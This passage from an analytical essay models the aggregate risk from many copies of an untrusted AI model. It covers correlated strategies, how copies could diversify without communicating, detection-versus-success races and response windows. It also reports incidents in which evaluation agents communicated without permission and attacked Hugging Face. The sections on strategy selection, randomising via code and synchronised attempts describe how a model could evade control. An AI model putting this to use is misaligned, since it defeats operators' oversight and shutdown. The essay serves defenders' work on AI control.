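The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of strategies. The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. A million copies that share ten strategies have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, while a hundred copies that each use a different strategy have a 63% chance. That risk would be 100% if exactly one of the hundred strategies were sure to work and nobody knew which. The operators' per-instance guarantee is the same in all of these cases. Whether instances of a real model can spread out like this is a separate question.

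Drug developers have to make the same distinction. According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, about 4% of preclinical programmes lead to a licensed drug. But companies often follow a successful drug with several more that act on the same biological target, so the success rate per target is only about 2%. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a developer needs 114 independent targets at 2% each. A developer who used the 4% figure would stop at 57 targets and have only a 68% chance.

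The average harm is the same in every row of the table, as it is with an unknown success rate, but a group with a single strategy concentrates its harms in one rare disaster. If each additional harm does more damage than the last, that disaster may be the worst outcome.

The 2009 paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes an extreme example of such a cost. A supplier has 20 customers, each of whom places an order with probability one half. The supplier can buy capacity cheaply in advance, but every order beyond that capacity costs about a million. If the orders are independent, capacity for 19 is almost always enough and the expected cost is 20. If either all the customers order or none do, the same plan has an expected cost of over 524,000.

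Insurers and financial regulators worry about failures that hit many users of one AI model at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of Kalinich, from the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many clients together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet of agents that all run on one underlying model. Independent losses tend to average out as a group grows, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents share a model, the fleet's expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) cannot fall below a certain level, however large the fleet becomes. Their numbers illustrate this pattern but don't measure its size.

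Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how much the financial system depends on any single model. That advice can increase the risk of catastrophe if one dangerous model is enough to cause it. If each model has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, an operator who uses one model has a 5% chance of running a dangerous one, while an operator who uses ten has about a 40% chance of running at least one. But using ten makes it extremely unlikely that all of them are dangerous, which helps if the operator can survive the failure of a few.

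Models from different companies may not be independent of each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. It concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Counting strategies probably has the same problem, because two attempts that look quite different may depend on the same weakness.

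### The effective number of attempts

In the example with a hundred copies, counting strategies was enough because each strategy always worked or never did. In general, the *effective number of attempts* is the number of independent attempts that would give the same aggregate risk as the correlated ones. If *A* is the aggregate risk and *p* is the average chance that one attempt succeeds,

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = ln(1 − *A*) / ln(1 − *p*).

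For the system with a 5% risk in its first month, sixty months count as one independent attempt if all the risk comes from one fixed fact, as 13 if the risk is the mixture that gave a 49% total risk, and as 60 if each month's risk is independent of the others.

Now suppose each strategy has a 10% chance of relying on a real weakness, and attempts on a real weakness succeed 10% of the time. One copy still has a 1% chance of success, but repeating a strategy can now succeed after the first attempt fails.

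| Strategies used by 100 copies | Chance of at least one harm | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 49% | 67 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 |

With one strategy, the first ten copies raise the chance to 6.5%, and the other ninety add only 3.5 points because the total can't exceed 10%. Ten strategies now produce most of the maximum chance. If a strategy works less reliably when its weakness is real, more copies can try it before further ones become redundant.

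The effective number of independent attempts can also be larger than the actual number of copies. If exactly one of a hundred strategies works and fifty copies each try a different one, the chance that one of them succeeds is 50%. It would take 69 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, to match that.

The average correlation between pairs of attempts isn't enough to calculate the effective number. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* considers a portfolio of 150 drug programmes and gives a 98.18% chance of at least three successes if they are independent, which corresponds to a 5% chance for each. It also considers the case where every pair has a correlation of 10%, and there the result depends on where the correlation comes from. If there is a 10% chance that some common factor makes all the programmes succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the chance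 of at least three successes is 89%. With the same pairwise correlation, the chance is only about 54% if the programmes instead share an unknown success rate that follows a Beta distribution.

### Why later strategies add less

Even when strategies are independent, each one adds less to the aggregate risk than the one before. If each of 100 strategies has a 1% chance of working, the first adds one percentage point, but the last adds only 0.37 points because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 works.

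The returns fall faster if an adversary uses its best strategies first. Suppose the best has a 20% chance of working, the next 10%, the next 5%, halving each time. One strategy gives a 20% chance of at least one success, two give 28% and three give 32%. The chance never exceeds about 35%, however many strategies and instances the adversary adds.

Overlap between strategies has a similar effect. Suppose the safeguards have exactly one of ten equally likely flaws. Strategy A exploits flaws 1 to 4, strategy B flaws 3 to 6, and strategy C flaws 7 to 9. On its own, B has a 40% chance of success and C has 30%. But if a group already uses A, B adds only flaws 5 and 6, or 20 percentage points, while C adds 30, so C is the better second strategy even though it is weaker on its own.

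Choosing a fixed number of strategies to cover as much as possible is known as the *maximum coverage* problem. The chance of at least one success has a property called *submodularity*, which means that adding an item to a larger collection never helps more than adding it to a smaller collection inside it. If *f*(*S*) is the chance that at least one strategy in the set *S* works, and *T* is a subset of *S*, then for any further strategy *i*

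*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ≤ *f*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*T*).

Finding the best set of *k* strategies can take an impractical amount of computing, but an adversary can come close by starting with the strategy most likely to succeed and then repeatedly adding whichever one raises the total chance of success most. Each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original gap is left, which is always below 37%, so the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance. This method requires good estimates of how the strategies overlap, and instances that know little about the safeguards may not have them.

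Defenders can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much risk a fix would remove. Fixing the weaknesses behind a few strategies removes most of the risk if those strategies account for most of the total, but blocking five strategies barely reduces it if there are hundreds of equally promising ones.

### Testing one strategy

In the earlier example, each of a hundred strategies has a 1% chance of relying on a real weakness, and works every time if it does. If evaluators run one of them 10,000 times and it never succeeds, they can correctly report a success rate very close to zero for that strategy. But the other 99 are still untested, so the aggregate risk from a group of instances that uses all hundred only falls from 63.4% to 63.0%. Because each strategy works either every time or never, the first failure was enough to rule this one out, and the other 9,999 runs added no information.

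Running each of the hundred strategies once would have found every real weakness. If attempts on a real weakness instead succeed only 10% of the time, a strategy needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing all hundred this way takes 2,900 runs, less than a third of what the evaluators used on one strategy.

A test report should therefore include the overall success rate, the number of different strategies the evaluators tried, and which failures came from the same weakness. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* makes a similar proposal for AI agents in general, calling for audits of how failures are correlated across a whole population alongside evaluations of individual models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* adds that auditors should check any measure of similarity against failures that matter in practice.

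Such a report still covers only the strategies that someone thought of. If evaluators test 60 of the 100 strategies and fix everything they find, the other 40 leave an aggregate risk of 33%. In practice, nobody knows how many strategies there are.

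## Can copies choose different strategies without communicating?

The 63% risk from a hundred copies with a hundred strategies assumes that no two copies pick the same strategy. Copies that cannot exchange messages would have to choose different strategies even though they all follow the same policy.

### Why identical players need chance or different inputs

In an *anti-coordination game*, two players do best by choosing different actions. *Dispersion Games* (Grenager, Powers and Shoham, 2002) extended this to any number of players and actions. Players in a dispersion game want to be spread as evenly as possible over the actions. With 100 players and 100 actions, the best outcome has one player on each action, and with 300 players it has three on each. Computers that share out work and robots that divide up the roles in a team face this problem.

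If players are identical, have the same information, cannot communicate and follow a rule that involves no chance, they will all choose the same action. Reasoning about what the others will do doesn't help them choose differently. If one player avoids the most obvious option because it expects the others to take it, the others will reason the same way, and they will all choose the second most obvious option.

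The smallest example is the XOR game, in which two players choose between two actions and score only if they differ. Identical players never score if they choose without randomness, but they score half the time if each tosses a coin. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes how a single exchange of random bits can solve larger versions of the game. Each player draws a string of random bits and shares it. If all the strings differ, the players can sort them, and each player takes the action that matches their string's place in the order. With 100 players and 20 bits each, all the strings differ about 99.5% of the time.

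Copies can also use differences in their inputs instead of choosing at random. If each copy's instructions contained a different number from 1 to 100, the rule "use the strategy with your number" would give every copy a different strategy. Real tasks rarely come with such numbers. A copy could calculate a number from the details of its task, but it couldn't know whether another copy had got the same one, so the result would be about as good as choosing at random.

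A rule meant to make two copies act differently may fail to do so. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players each choose one of five levers and score if they choose the same one, but each sees the levers numbered differently. If both switch to the lever the other just chose, they only swap places, so exactly one of them must switch. To achieve this, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed that both start with their own lever 1, and that a player switch only if the other's lever has a higher number than its own. But if the first levers differ, each player sees the other on a number above 1, and both switch. Each then sees the other on lever 1, which is lower than its new choice, so both stay on different levers and never score.

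Choosing different strategies is easier for agents that can try many times. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings give identical agents a shared random number in every round. The number means nothing by itself, but the agents gradually learn which communication channel to use for each value, until no two collide. This requires memory and feedback over many rounds, which an instance that exists for only one task doesn't have.

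### How far random choice gets

Suppose *n* copies each choose one of *m* strategies at random, with equal probability. A given strategy goes unused with probability (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the average number of strategies in use is

*m*[1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

If 100 copies each pick one of 100 strategies at random, they try about 63 different strategies on average. The chance that every copy picks a different one is less than 1 in 10<sup>42</sup>, but the group can succeed without covering every strategy. If each strategy has an independent 1% chance of working, trying 63 gives the group about a 47% chance of at least one success.

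| Copies | Strategies in use, on average | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9% |
| 50 | 39 | 33% |
| 100 | 63 | 47% |
| 200 | 87 | 58% |
| 300 | 95 | 62% |
| 500 | 99 | 63% |

A group of 100 copies therefore loses about 16 percentage points by not communicating, and tripling the number of copies recovers nearly all of that loss. The loss is small for small groups, whose copies rarely choose the same strategy, and for large groups, which have enough copies to make up for the duplicates.

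Choosing each strategy with equal probability is best only when all strategies are equally promising. Suppose exactly one of two strategies works, and there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If two copies both choose the first, they succeed 60% of the time. If each copy instead independently chooses the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%, at least one is right 76% of the time. If the copies were assigned different strategies, one of them would always succeed.

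### The best policy that all copies can share

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) is about teams whose members all have the same goal and policy. The researchers expect such teams to become common, partly because many artificial agents will run the same software.

In the paper's main example, two self-driving taxis can each serve either of two groups of passengers. The team scores 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis follow the same rule and it involves no chance, they always choose the same group and score 1. If each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose, the average score is 1.5, the best possible with any shared rule. One taxi cannot improve on this by changing only its own choice, because the other still goes to each group half the time.

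Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If no small change to a shared policy would help the team, then no single member can help by acting differently, however large its change. To see why, suppose one member could help by switching to some action. The whole team could then shift a tiny amount of probability towards that action. When this changed anyone's behaviour, it would almost always change only one member's, so the team would gain. A small change would therefore improve the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption.

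Two members can still do better by changing their strategies together. If one taxi begins to favour one group even slightly, the second taxi should always go to the other group. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, small differences between members can always improve a shared policy that relies on chance. In their tests, between 36% and 60% of randomly generated games with two to five players had a best shared policy that relied on chance. Copies that spread out at random could therefore do better if anything made them slightly different and let them take account of the difference.

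Plans that need an exact division of roles are much harder. In another of their examples, ten robots score slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes one action and the other nine take another, and they score exactly 1 if all ten take a third, safe action. If the robots choose at random, they do best when each has a 10% probability of taking the first action, but this produces the right division only 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is the safe action. Aggregate risk concerns harms for which one success is enough, so copies can tolerate far more duplication than these robots can.

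### What a team loses against an opponent

In the cases so far, no opponent has been trying to predict which strategies the copies will use. In 1997, von Stengel and Koller described a team that faces an opponent with exactly opposite interests. The members can agree in advance how likely each of them is to take each action, but each must then choose an action at random, independently of the others. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* is the plan that gives the team the best result it can guarantee under these rules, together with the opponent's best reply.

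Ten people want to leave a building that has two doors, and they succeed only if they all use the unguarded one. The guard knows their plan but not their random draws. If they share one coin toss, they all use the same door and get past the guard half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, the chance that all ten choose the unguarded door is 1 in 1,024, and no other plan with separate draws does better. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, call the ratio between these two success rates the *price of uncorrelation*. They prove that its maximum for a team of *t* members with *m* actions each is *m*<sup>*t*−1</sup>. This example reaches that maximum, which is 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512.

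If one escape is enough, however, two people assigned to different doors always get one person out, even if the guard knows the plan, and they don't need a shared coin. Two identical copies can't be assigned to different doors, so each has to toss a coin, and at least one escapes 75% of the time. With ten copies, this rises to 99.9%. A large group that needs only one success can therefore manage without shared randomness, although it is very valuable to a team whose members must all do the same thing.

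Spreading out can also be a disadvantage. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) analyzes a team that travels over parallel roads while an opponent adds a toll to one of them. The team pays once for every road it uses, so it does best when all its members take the same randomly chosen road. If they choose separately, the amount the team pays is multiplied by the average number of roads in use. With 100 members and 100 roads, that factor is 63, as before.

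A team whose members can exchange messages can do more than share a coin flip. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a device that only tells each member what to do from one that also takes in members' reports of what they have seen. Copies with a shared forum have something like the second device.

### How alike copies are in practice

The calculations above assume that the copies choose evenly among the strategies, but current models rarely choose evenly. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group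 of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have discussed their plans.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured the same tendency across 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh gave each model 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. For the 20 requests that Parikh could compare with published data on American students, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers.

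Parikh mainly compared models with one another, whereas aggregate risk depends on how much copies of a single model differ. A model can answer differently from other models even when its own copies all agree. When asked for a cheese, most models said cheddar, but Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs. Consistency also varies between closely related models. One version of DeepSeek's V3 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while a later version built from the same base did so in only 7. An update can therefore change how much copies differ, even if nobody intended it to.

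Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that models' longer answers are alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that the river dominated, appearing in 80.5% of answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. They also criticised the original measure of similarity because 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still counted as alike.

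Rare answers matter most for aggregate risk. If one copy in 10,000 gives a particular answer, a group of 100 copies will seldom produce it, but a million copies will produce it about a hundred times. The next table again assumes 100 strategies, each with a 1% chance of working, and compares three hypothetical ways for copies to choose among them.

| How each copy chooses | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies |
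|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among all 100 | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| A favourite 95% of the time, otherwise evenly among the rest | 5.7% | 63% | 63% |
| A favourite 90% of the time, a runner-up in 90% of the remaining cases, and so on | 2.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

A strongly favoured strategy protects the operator of a small group of copies, but it protects the operator of a large group only if the other choices are concentrated too. Parikh's results suggest that they can be. Models that didn't name ketchup as a condiment named mustard 91% of the time, and those that didn't name Edison as an inventor named Tesla 95% of the time. If each strategy took a similarly large share of the choices left over by more common ones, even a million copies would use only about seven strategies. Parikh's data are too sparse to show whether the decline stays this steep among the very rare answers that a million copies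 would reach.

### Can models choose at random?

To choose different strategies without communicating, copies of a model would need a way to randomise. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the patrol inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the patrol chooses evenly, this attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models' choices were so uneven that the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

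The models understood what an even choice was but couldn't make one. Changing the token-sampling settings did not solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 and asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it always answered 42. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 448 problems that each asked for a random draw from some distribution. A model passed a problem if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from correct draws. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, both less than a much smaller Qwen model.

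These results show a real difficulty for models that have only their own text to work with, but many agents can also run programs. Gu and colleagues found that strong models, when given a random number, could reliably turn it into a choice with the right probabilities. An agent that can run programs can get that number from the computer with a single command.

### Choosing differently without messages

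Copies of one model are good at making the same choice. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions with several equally valid answers. The models succeeded by picking the same answer without communicating. They often did as well as people or better, but did worse when the natural choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups.

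The same tendency is a disadvantage when copies need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers about 53,000 games, many of them between two copies of the same model. The copies did well when both gained from the same action, but they tended to choose the same action even when they needed different ones. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help and could make things worse, since it might lead both to use the same rule of thumb.

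*Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the "symmetry trap". In its tests, agents chose targets and, in one task, had to divide them up. When the software always picked the most probable token, the agents never completed that task, even when one was publicly the leader and the other the follower. Adding randomness made them choose differently on some steps but made them worse at tasks where they had to agree. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the targets, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same one.

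Repeated play doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the El Farol bar problem, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone predicts the crowd the same way, everyone goes or everyone stays home. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that in a simplified version of this problem, players who all predict the same way either fall into repeating cycles or waste space. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested language models on a similar problem and found that they coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

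All of these games are harder than the problem facing untrusted instances. In some of them, the whole task fails if two copies choose the same target. A thousand untrusted instances, however, can still try a hundred different strategies even if 900 of them repeat a strategy that another copy has tried.

### What communication adds

In its August experiments, Anthropic also tested a group of agents that could communicate. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and their own computers, and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each pointed at a particular part of the code, found 21. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets.

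Differences in token use and search area, as well as communication, help explain why the group found more than twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, while roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Counting only the core code, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

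The independent agents also didn't have to work out how to spread out, since Anthropic had already assigned them different places to search. A fair test of communication would give two groups the same instructions, search area and number of tokens, but give only one group a forum. The experiment does show that copies with a forum can divide up work, since members of that group built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaws.

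The overlap of 12 also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there were to find. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If the roughly 133 flaws it found in the core code were also 57% of those the model could find there, the total would be about 230. This is probably too low, because agents built on one model tend to notice the same flaws, which increases the overlap.

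### Group size changes what copies agree on

Contact between copies can also make them more alike. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. They measured how likely four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were to choose each word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups.

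Small groups could settle on either word, but as group size increased, one particular word became more likely to win, until the outcome was certain. The group size at which it became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, GPT-4o agents agreed on the same word in 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown and in every run in the largest. Groups didn't always choose the word their members initially preferred. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more chose the other.

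In an article for City St George's, University of London, Quadir quotes the study's senior author, Baronchelli, as saying that testing a single group size is not enough. Quadir also explains that the "misalignment" in the title is a mismatch between the group's choice and its members' preferences, not a departure from human values. The game rewards agreement, so it can't show whether copies would spread out if that served them better. It does show that an evaluator can't predict what a group will do from one isolated copy's preferences.

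Other studies also find conformity in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) reports that conformity and behaviour resembling collusion arose often under a wide range of conditions, and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them. Communication can therefore increase the number of strategies a group covers if agents use it to divide up work, or reduce that number if they use it to follow the majority.

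### Would varied inputs undo the sameness?

Most of these tests gave every copy the same request, whereas real instances have different users, documents and tools. Anthropic therefore expects agents to vary more in real use than in its experiments, though it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Changing only the wording of a request seems to make little difference. In *Artificial Hivemind*, answers to reworded versions of a request were only 0.04 less similar than answers to the original, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for originality made answers more varied in style and reduced the share of the most common idea, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, they gave 12 different answers instead of 4, but 44% chose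 durian.

Real tasks differ in more important ways than wording, though. An instance that edits billing software and one that answers customers' emails have different permissions and face different safeguards, so a strategy available to one may not be available to the other. Even if both rank the strategies the same way, each has to take the best one available to it. Their tasks then determine which strategies they use, much as the numbers from 1 to 100 would. Small details can also matter. Gu and colleagues found that changing the order of five listed options changed which ones a model favoured.

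Varied tasks are less likely to lead instances to different strategies when the instances share the same surroundings. The leader and follower in *Theory of Scene* had different inputs and still chose the same targets, so different inputs lead to different choices only if the shared policy responds to the difference.

These studies measured how models choose words, metaphors, levers and branch names, not how an untrusted model chooses among ways of causing harm. A model may behave differently when it has a reason to vary its choices. The sameness they found makes it plausible that a hundred instances with similar tasks would try only a few strategies. It is weak evidence that a million instances with different tasks would do the same, because even rare choices would occur many times among that many instances. An operator who wants to treat sameness as a safeguard would have to measure it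 on the instances' real tasks, and again after every model update.

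## Does catching one attempt stop the others?

In the calculations so far, failed attempts have had no consequences for the model, so extra attempts could only raise the total risk. But each attempt gives the operators a chance to discover that the model is working against them. If they stop every instance after the first catch, the remaining attempts will not happen.

### A race between success and detection

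People in computer security often point out that a defender has to protect everything, while an intruder needs only one way in. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued that intruders have a similar problem, because the defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and the further an intrusion spreads, the more likely someone is to notice.

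*Catching AIs red-handed*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI control, applies the same reasoning to untrusted models. A model risks being caught each time it tries to escape its operators' control, and once it is caught, later attempts are much less likely to work. Redwood therefore proposes judging safeguards by whether the operators would catch a hostile model before it caused a catastrophe.

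Suppose that attempts come one at a time. Each succeeds with probability *s*. The operators catch it, and prevent the harm, with probability *c*. Otherwise it fails and nobody notices. Let *P* be the chance that an attempt succeeds before the first catch. An attempt that fails unnoticed leaves the situation as it was, so

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*P*, which gives *P* = *s*/(*s* + *c*).

If *s* is 1% and *c* is 50%, *P* is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. A model that plans a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, one that plans two has a 1.5% chance, and one that plans a million has about a 2% chance. If catching one attempt didn't stop the others, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

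In the earlier example with a million instances, where *s* was 2% and *c* was 90%, the attempts caused 20 harms on average. If they had come one at a time and the operators had stopped at the first catch, the chance of any harm would have been 2.2%.

The overall chance of success here depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*. Suppose a model finds a more cautious method that makes each attempt ten times less likely to be caught but also ten times less likely to succeed. The model can keep trying for much longer before it is caught, but its overall chance of success is still 2%.

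### Attempts per response window

Operators usually can't stop every instance as soon as they catch one attempt. The other instances keep running while someone reads the alert, works out what it means and shuts them down. The *response window* is the time from the first detectable attempt until all instances have stopped.

Suppose that *b* attempts run before anyone can respond. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*b*</sup>. The model gets another window only if all *b* attempts fail unnoticed, which has probability (1 − *s* − *c*)<sup>*b*</sup>. The same reasoning as before gives

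*P* = [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*b*</sup>] / [1 − (1 − *s* − *c*)<sup>*b*</sup>].

With *b* = 1, this is *s*/(*s* + *c*) again. The table keeps *s* at 1% and *c* at 50%.

| Attempts per window | Chance of at least one catch in the first window | Chance of at least one success before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 63% |

With 100 attempts in a response window, the operators catch about 50, but all 100 have finished by the time anyone acts. The risk is therefore 63%, the same as without a stop. The formula doesn't include the total number of attempts the model has planned, so an operator who relies on catching attempts needs to limit the number in each response window.

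The result hardly changes if attempts arrive in a steady stream instead of in batches. The total risk is 10.4% if nine more attempts happen between the first catch and the stop, and 64% if 99 more happen.

The number of attempts in a window is the attempt rate times the window's length. At 20 attempts an hour, a half-hour window allows ten attempts and a five-hour window allows a hundred. If each instance makes attempts at a fixed rate, an operator who runs ten times as many instances has to respond ten times as fast to keep the risk the same. Anderson notes that running agents in parallel lets an attacker do more before the defenders respond.

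An untrusted model might also make its attempts all at once. Its instances could agree on a time or react to the same event. If all *n* instances make an attempt within one window, the risk is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same as if the operators had no plan to stop. Operators can't rule this out by measuring the average rate of attempts in quiet periods.

The length of the window also affects which strategy is best for the attacker. Compare a bold strategy, with a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught per attempt, with a quiet one, with a 0.5% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught. If attempts come one at a time, the quiet strategy succeeds 9% of the time and the bold one 2%. With 100 attempts in a window, the bold strategy succeeds 63% of the time and the quiet one 40%. If the number of instances changes, safeguards may therefore face a different kind of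 attempt from the one operators tested them against.

Operators can avoid much of this problem by delaying the effects of an instance's work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the claim that a developer will take down a coding agent after confirming that it is scheming. One objection is that the agent's code could reach a product before the take-down. The proposed answer is to hold all code until it passes a review, so that harmful code can't spread while people decide what to do. If scheming is detected later, staff trace everything the instance has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build and check it again. A hundred attempts might then be waiting for review when the operators catch the first, but none would have taken effect. This works for code and other products that can wait, but not for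 actions that take effect immediately, such as sending a message to someone outside the company.

### Response times in two incidents

Two incidents in July 2026 show how long response windows can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the response window began with the first action that monitoring could have detected, up to three days before the alert, so it was much longer than an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

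The other incident took place in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), staff traced an alert on 27 June to the evaluation but decided that it didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made repairs, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after a third alert, on 19 July, and blocked the evaluation completely the next day.

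The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the first compromise of Hugging Face and 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. A rule to stop all the agents at the first alert could have prevented the attack, even if stopping them had taken a week. The evaluations would have had to stay stopped until someone understood what the agents were doing.

Attempts can also become more frequent during a window. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents were communicating within a few hours of the first message, and that hundreds joined the attack within hours of one agent's discovery. An operator who calculates *b* from the rate at the start of an incident may therefore get a value that is far too low.

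OpenAI has since shortened its intended response time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which did not cover these evaluations in July, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but a day would have been ample time to apply the 30-minute rule.

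Both organisations had switched off some safeguards for their tests, so the incidents provide little information about *s* or *c* in ordinary use. They are better evidence about how people respond to alerts.

### When does a failure count as a catch?

Redwood points out that safeguards can stop an attempt without anyone learning of it, and such attempts don't count towards *c*. For example, software might discard a slightly suspicious action and ask the model for another, and send only very suspicious actions to a human auditor. If safeguards block half of all attempts but auditors recognise only a tenth of the blocked ones, *c* is 5% rather than 50%, and the risk for attempts made one at a time rises from 2% to 17%.

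Redwood sets a high standard for a catch. The operators must find inputs on which the deployed model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it weren't looking for opportunities. This may take a long investigation, which extends the response window if the instances keep running. Redwood suggests that the developer could shut the model down temporarily while it investigates. Under OpenAI's similar 30-minute rule, staff have to show that an alert is false to keep the instances running.

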